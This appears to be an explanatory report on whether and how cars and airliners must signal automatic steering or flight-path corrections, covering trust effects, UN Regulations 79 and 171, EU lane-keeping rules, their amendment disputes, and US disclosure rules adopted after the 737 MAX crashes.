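Silent corrections can lead people to trust a safety system too little or too much. Suppose a car silently corrects its driver 60 times in a year. Fifty of the corrections prevent a scrape, and ten are mistaken responses to shadows. After a year without scrapes, the driver might decide they don't need the system and switch off something that was helping about once a week. Or they might give the system all the credit, without knowing that one in six of its corrections was a mistake.

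Researchers have observed part of this in laboratory experiments, where people who got hidden help steering a dot felt more in control and rarely noticed the help. Field studies have not shown that silent filters lead to either mistake over months of use. One wheelchair user's comments show how the first might happen. He said that the chair "made no difference" to his driving and that he wouldn't use it. The researchers thought he was probably right, because he was the most experienced driver in the group. A poor driver whose chair corrected him silently could sincerely say the same thing and be wrong.

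Too many notices can also distort trust. For example, a driver who changes lanes without signalling 20 times a week and accidentally drifts out of the lane once a month would hear about 88 beeps a month, only one of which matters. Ignoring the beeps would be reasonable on most days, but dangerous when the car really drifts.

Researchers have observed this effect, or at least its results. F-16 pilots ignored their early warnings and switched them off, and drivers have told researchers that annoyance is a main reason for turning warnings off. But these alerts required people to act. A notice that a correction has already happened requires no action from the driver, which could make it less annoying or easier to ignore. The wheelchair's voice is closer to such a notice, but complaints from one in ten users are too little evidence to show which effect it has.

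Drivers seem to tolerate warnings they can overlook. In the cars that Cox and colleagues checked, a visual speed warning was on in 70% of those that had one, but the optional sound was on in only 14%. Factory settings probably explain some of this gap. At least one Mazda model ships with the warnings off, and only 2% of Mazdas had the sound on, compared with 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias that offered it. In a separate survey by IIHS researchers, more than 60% of drivers had said they would be open to leaving such a sound on.

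## What safety rules require to be disclosed

In countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle rules, a car must show a light whenever it corrects the driver's steering, and must also make a sound if a lane correction goes on too long. US aviation law relies more on telling people in advance. Since the 737 MAX crashes, it has required manufacturers to tell the regulator about systems that can change an airliner's path without a command from the crew, and pilots' manuals must describe them.

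### A light for every steering correction

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers the steering of cars, vans, buses and lorries, normally requires the angle of the road wheels to keep a continuous relationship to the angle of the steering wheel. It exempts systems that correct the steering, so a car may turn the road wheels six degrees when the driver steers for ten, as long as it signals the change.

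The regulation's term for such a system is "corrective steering function". It changes the angle of the wheels for a limited time to counter a sudden sideways force such as a gust of wind, to keep the vehicle stable, or to stop it leaving its lane. A light must come on immediately and stay on until the correction ends, for at least one second. The rule sets no minimum size for a correction, so one of half a degree triggers the same light as one of five degrees.

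Some lane corrections also require a sound. If a single correction lasts more than 10 seconds in a car or van, or 30 seconds in a bus or lorry, a sound must continue until the correction ends. A sound must also accompany the second correction within three minutes if the driver does not steer during it. From the third correction onwards, each sound must last at least 10 seconds longer than the one before.

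Suppose a driver lets go of the wheel and the car makes four corrections of four seconds each within three minutes. The first correction triggers only a light, and the second adds a sound. If that sound lasts four seconds, the sound must last at least 14 seconds at the third correction and 24 at the fourth. If the driver steers a little during each correction, the car still shows the light each time but does not have to make a sound.

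The regulation does not explain these conditions, but they suggest that the light is meant to tell the driver about the correction and the sound to get an inactive driver steering again.

Drivers must also be able to override any of these systems by a deliberate action. The regulation's introduction gives the example of avoiding an unforeseen object in the road. The requirement rules out driver assistance that keeps final control of the steering, such as the by-wire override that Katzourakis and colleagues tested.

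The force needed to override a correction may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton metres. The car in the first experiment by Hesse and colleagues applied about that much torque, and most drivers could not keep control when it swerved by mistake. The limit ensures that most drivers are strong enough to override a correction, but it does not ensure that they can do so in time.

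### A stronger signal for emergency steering

An emergency steering function steers the car to avoid a collision. The situations listed in the regulation include a driver starting to change lanes towards a vehicle in the next lane, so the regulation probably covers a filter that turns the road wheels less than the driver asked because a car is alongside. The car must alert the driver with a light, plus either a sound or a touch signal, no later than when the intervention starts, so a silent version of that filter would not comply.

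Under the same regulation, the system must not take the car off the road or into another road user. It may cross a lane marking only to bring the car back into its original lane. On a side with no marking, it may move the car by at most 0.75 metres.

Manufacturers may reuse the signals of other warning systems, such as the beep for a vehicle in the blind spot or an imminent collision. Drivers then don't have to learn another sound, but the same beep can mean either that they should act or that the car is already acting. The rule also allows the signal to start at the same time as the swerve, which may be too late to prepare the driver. In the German experiments, even warnings that came slightly before the swerve did not reliably help drivers. The signal may be more useful for helping drivers understand the swerve afterwards.

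### Disputes over the wording

These requirements date from 2018. *UN R79* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists many paragraphs changed by a revision that adapts the regulation to driverless vehicles, but the list does not include the signals for corrective and emergency steering. Other amendments have changed some details, and governments and manufacturers have argued over several of them.

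In 2017, OICA, the international association of car makers, proposed letting the flashing stability-control light also signal steering corrections. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2017) records the proposal's adoption. The regulation now allows this if the stability-control system controls the correction.

The published summary does not explain why the steering and brakes share a light. A plausible reason is that both respond to the same skid, so a second light would add little to the warning that the road is slippery. However, a driver who sees the shared light cannot tell that the car has changed the steering as well as braked a wheel.

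The 2018 wording also required the shared light only while the intervention lasted, without the one-second minimum, so a 0.2-second correction could have produced one brief blink. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) reports that in 2019 the UN adopted a French proposal to make sure drivers could see the flashing light well enough. The same amendment gave signals for emergency steering priority over signals for smaller corrections.

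In September 2019, OICA and CLEPA, which represent manufacturers and parts suppliers, also proposed allowing a touch signal instead of the sound in vehicles with an approved lane-departure warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they wanted to allow the signal in places besides the steering wheel, such as the seat, because some drivers misuse the system by taking their hands off the wheel. By November they had narrowed the proposal to buses. The version the UN adopted, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), applies only to buses and does not allow a touch signal through the steering wheel alone.

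The summaries do not explain why the vibration option was dropped for cars. Perhaps regulators thought that alarms in a bus would disturb passengers, or that bus drivers were less likely to ignore a vibration. In the field study that Cox and colleagues cited, drivers strongly preferred a vibrating seat to a beep. That seems to favor extending the option to cars, though the drivers were choosing a signal for drifting out of their lane. The sound in the UN rule is partly for people who have stopped steering, and the signal they find most pleasant may not be the one most likely to rouse them.

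### When an intervention starts

A rule that a signal must come "immediately" is hard to enforce unless testers can tell when the intervention began. Suppose a car's computer decides to steer, the motor starts turning the wheels 0.1 seconds later, and the car visibly changes direction 0.4 seconds after the decision. A light that comes on 0.3 seconds after the decision is late if the intervention began with the decision or the motor, but early if it began when the car visibly changed direction.

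In January 2026, France proposed that manufacturers define a clear and accessible way to determine this moment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The discussion concerned the risk mitigation function, an automated emergency response that activates when the driver is incapacitated or does not respond. France later explained that it had come across a case during market surveillance, authorities' checks on vehicles on sale.

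France's July version, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required manufacturers to identify the electronic signal that marks the start of an intervention and to supply the tools to read it from the car's internal network. This requirement was not limited to risk mitigation functions. OICA proposed a simpler rule for those functions only, in which the command to switch on the hazard lights would count as the start of the intervention. In the test, that command would come at least five seconds after a warning to the driver.

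In September, France withdrew its text and the UN working party adopted an amended version of OICA's, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A final vote is due in March 2027.

OICA's approach makes testing easier, but it partly defines the event by the signal meant to announce it. If a car began to slow down half a second before it sent the command for the hazard lights, a test based on that command would not count the half second. The proposal also doesn't specify when a corrective or emergency steering intervention starts, although both kinds of signal depend on it. With France's method, testers could have compared the time of the light with an electronic record of the car's decision, but manufacturers would have had more work.

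### Lane keeping in the European Union

The EU requires cars and vans to have an emergency lane-keeping system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646*, which has applied since July 2022, sets nearly the same requirements as the UN steering rules, including a light for at least one second, a sound during corrections of more than 10 seconds or repeated corrections without steering by the driver, and a 50-newton limit on the force needed to override. The regulation also covers cars that correct their course by braking individual wheels. The sound for a long correction can stop if the driver shows an intention to leave the lane.

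The system must also warn drivers who drift out of their lane. The warning must use two of three channels (light, sound and touch), or a single sound or touch signal that indicates the direction of the drift. Under the regulation, a lane-keeping correction counts as a touch warning, so a car that flashes a warning light and steers back meets the requirement without making a sound.

Counting the correction as a touch warning makes sense if the steering wheel moves in the driver's hands. But the regulation counts it as one even if the wheel stays still, as it may in a by-wire car or one that corrects with its brakes. The driver may then feel only a nudge that could have come from the wind, and has to rely on the light to identify the cause. Manufacturers may use the system's fault light for this by making it flash.

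The system has to warn at dashed lines but need not correct. The Commission explained that drivers may legally cross these lines, that current technology struggles to tell whether they mean to, and that unnecessary corrections might lead drivers to switch the system off and lose its protection. This reasoning supports limiting corrections but has little bearing on whether to announce the ones that remain.

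The Commission did not explain its rules on switching the system off, but they seem to reflect the same concern. Drivers must be able to easily silence the lane-departure sounds without disabling the warning or the correction, so someone who finds the beeps annoying can keep the steering help. Switching off the whole system must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on the next time the driver starts the car. A steady light must show when the system is off or faulty, which warns drivers not to expect a correction.

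Other countries are adopting the same approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN regulation based on the EU rules came into force in January 2026. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025), would apply these rules to new models from November 2027 and to all new cars and light vans a year later.

### Assistance that works all the time

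In a car that steers continuously, a light for each correction would be of little use because it would almost always be on. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Its introduction calls for giving drivers enough information to supervise the assistance. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn drivers who stop paying attention and come to a halt if they do not respond.

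UNECE's stated reasoning is that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work every time and supervise it less, or even to mistake it for full automation. A signal that reports each correction would not solve this problem, because it would not show drivers which situations the system cannot handle.

UNECE therefore relies more on standing notices. It requires manufacturers to provide educational material, though it acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authorities can guarantee that drivers will read and understand it. UNECE also says that manufacturers should not use marketing terms that national authorities have found misleading. This is sensible because many drivers probably learn what a system does from its name. The survey of car owners cited by GAO suggests that there are many misunderstandings to correct.

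Concern about distraction has also influenced the rules. An amendment to the UN steering regulation, in force since January 2024, dealt with how a car indicates that it has reached a road where its automatic lane-change function works. According to the justification quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a "prominent" indication might distract or annoy drivers just when they needed to pay full attention. That indication shows that a function is available, not that the car has made a correction, but the same objection could apply to a steering light.

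### What makes a signal stronger

The table separates the reasons that appear in the rules from those that seem likely.

| Intervention | Required signal | Reason given | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any steering correction | Light | None | To show that the system caused the movement |
| Long lane correction, or repeated ones without steering | Light and sound | None | To get the driver steering again |
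| Emergency steering | Light, plus sound or touch, by the start | None | To stop a startled driver from fighting the swerve |
| Continuous assistance | Information for supervising, and warnings to inattentive drivers | Drivers may trust the system too much | A light for each correction would rarely go out |

Safety rules tend to require stronger signals for longer interventions, but not always for larger ones. A gentle lane correction needs a sound once it has lasted 10 seconds, while a sharp half-second correction in a skid needs only a light. Emergency steering requires two kinds of signal even if it moves the car by less than 0.75 metres. The required signal seems to depend more on the intervention's purpose and the driver's behaviour than on how far the result departs from the driver's command.

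The UN steering rules make reasonable demands on the driver's attention. They do not require a sound during a skid, and the US simulator study found that drivers who heard one then left the road more often. The rules mostly require a sound when the driver has had several seconds to notice what is happening or has stopped steering. The exception is emergency steering, for which manufacturers can choose a touch signal instead.

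None of the steering signals has to show how much the car changed the driver's command or why. A driver gets the same light whether the car reduces ten degrees of steering to six or to nine. Under the rules, drivers should know a correction is happening, but manufacturers decide whether to give them the information they would need to learn from it or to judge their own part in a crash.

### What pilots learn in advance

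The US passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, after the two MAX crashes. The Act covers any airliner system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed. MCAS fits this description.

Manufacturers must tell the FAA how such a system is designed, how it operates, what it is for and how it can fail. They must also report later changes that would materially alter this information. The FAA must ensure that flight crew manuals describe how the system works and what to do if it fails or behaves abnormally. Airlines also receive these manuals and can use them in training.

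This disclosure duty requires a standing notice but does not require a light when the system acts. For a car's steering, the UN rules require the light but contain much less about what the driver should know beforehand. One likely reason is that airlines train and test their pilots on each type of aircraft, whereas anyone with a licence can buy and drive an unfamiliar car. A regulator can therefore rely on pilots to know what is in the manual more than it can rely on drivers.

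The act would have required a description of MCAS in the manuals before Lion Air flight 610. It would have added less for the crew of Ethiopian flight 302, whose revised manual already covered the fault. It is unclear how well the act's wording fits a safety filter. On flight 1549, the software weakened a command that the captain was giving. A manufacturer could argue that the crew commanded the movement and the system only limited it, although the captain had not commanded the reduction. A broader disclosure duty would cover systems that change a command as well as those that act without one.

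Car rules may move a little towards the aviation model. The EU makes manufacturers list the situations in which lane keeping switches itself off, but the list goes into the test report. In May 2026, Australia proposed amending the equivalent UN regulation so that the vehicle's operating instructions would include these situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Before relying on lane keeping on a motorway, an owner could then find out that, for example, hitching up a trailer turns it off.
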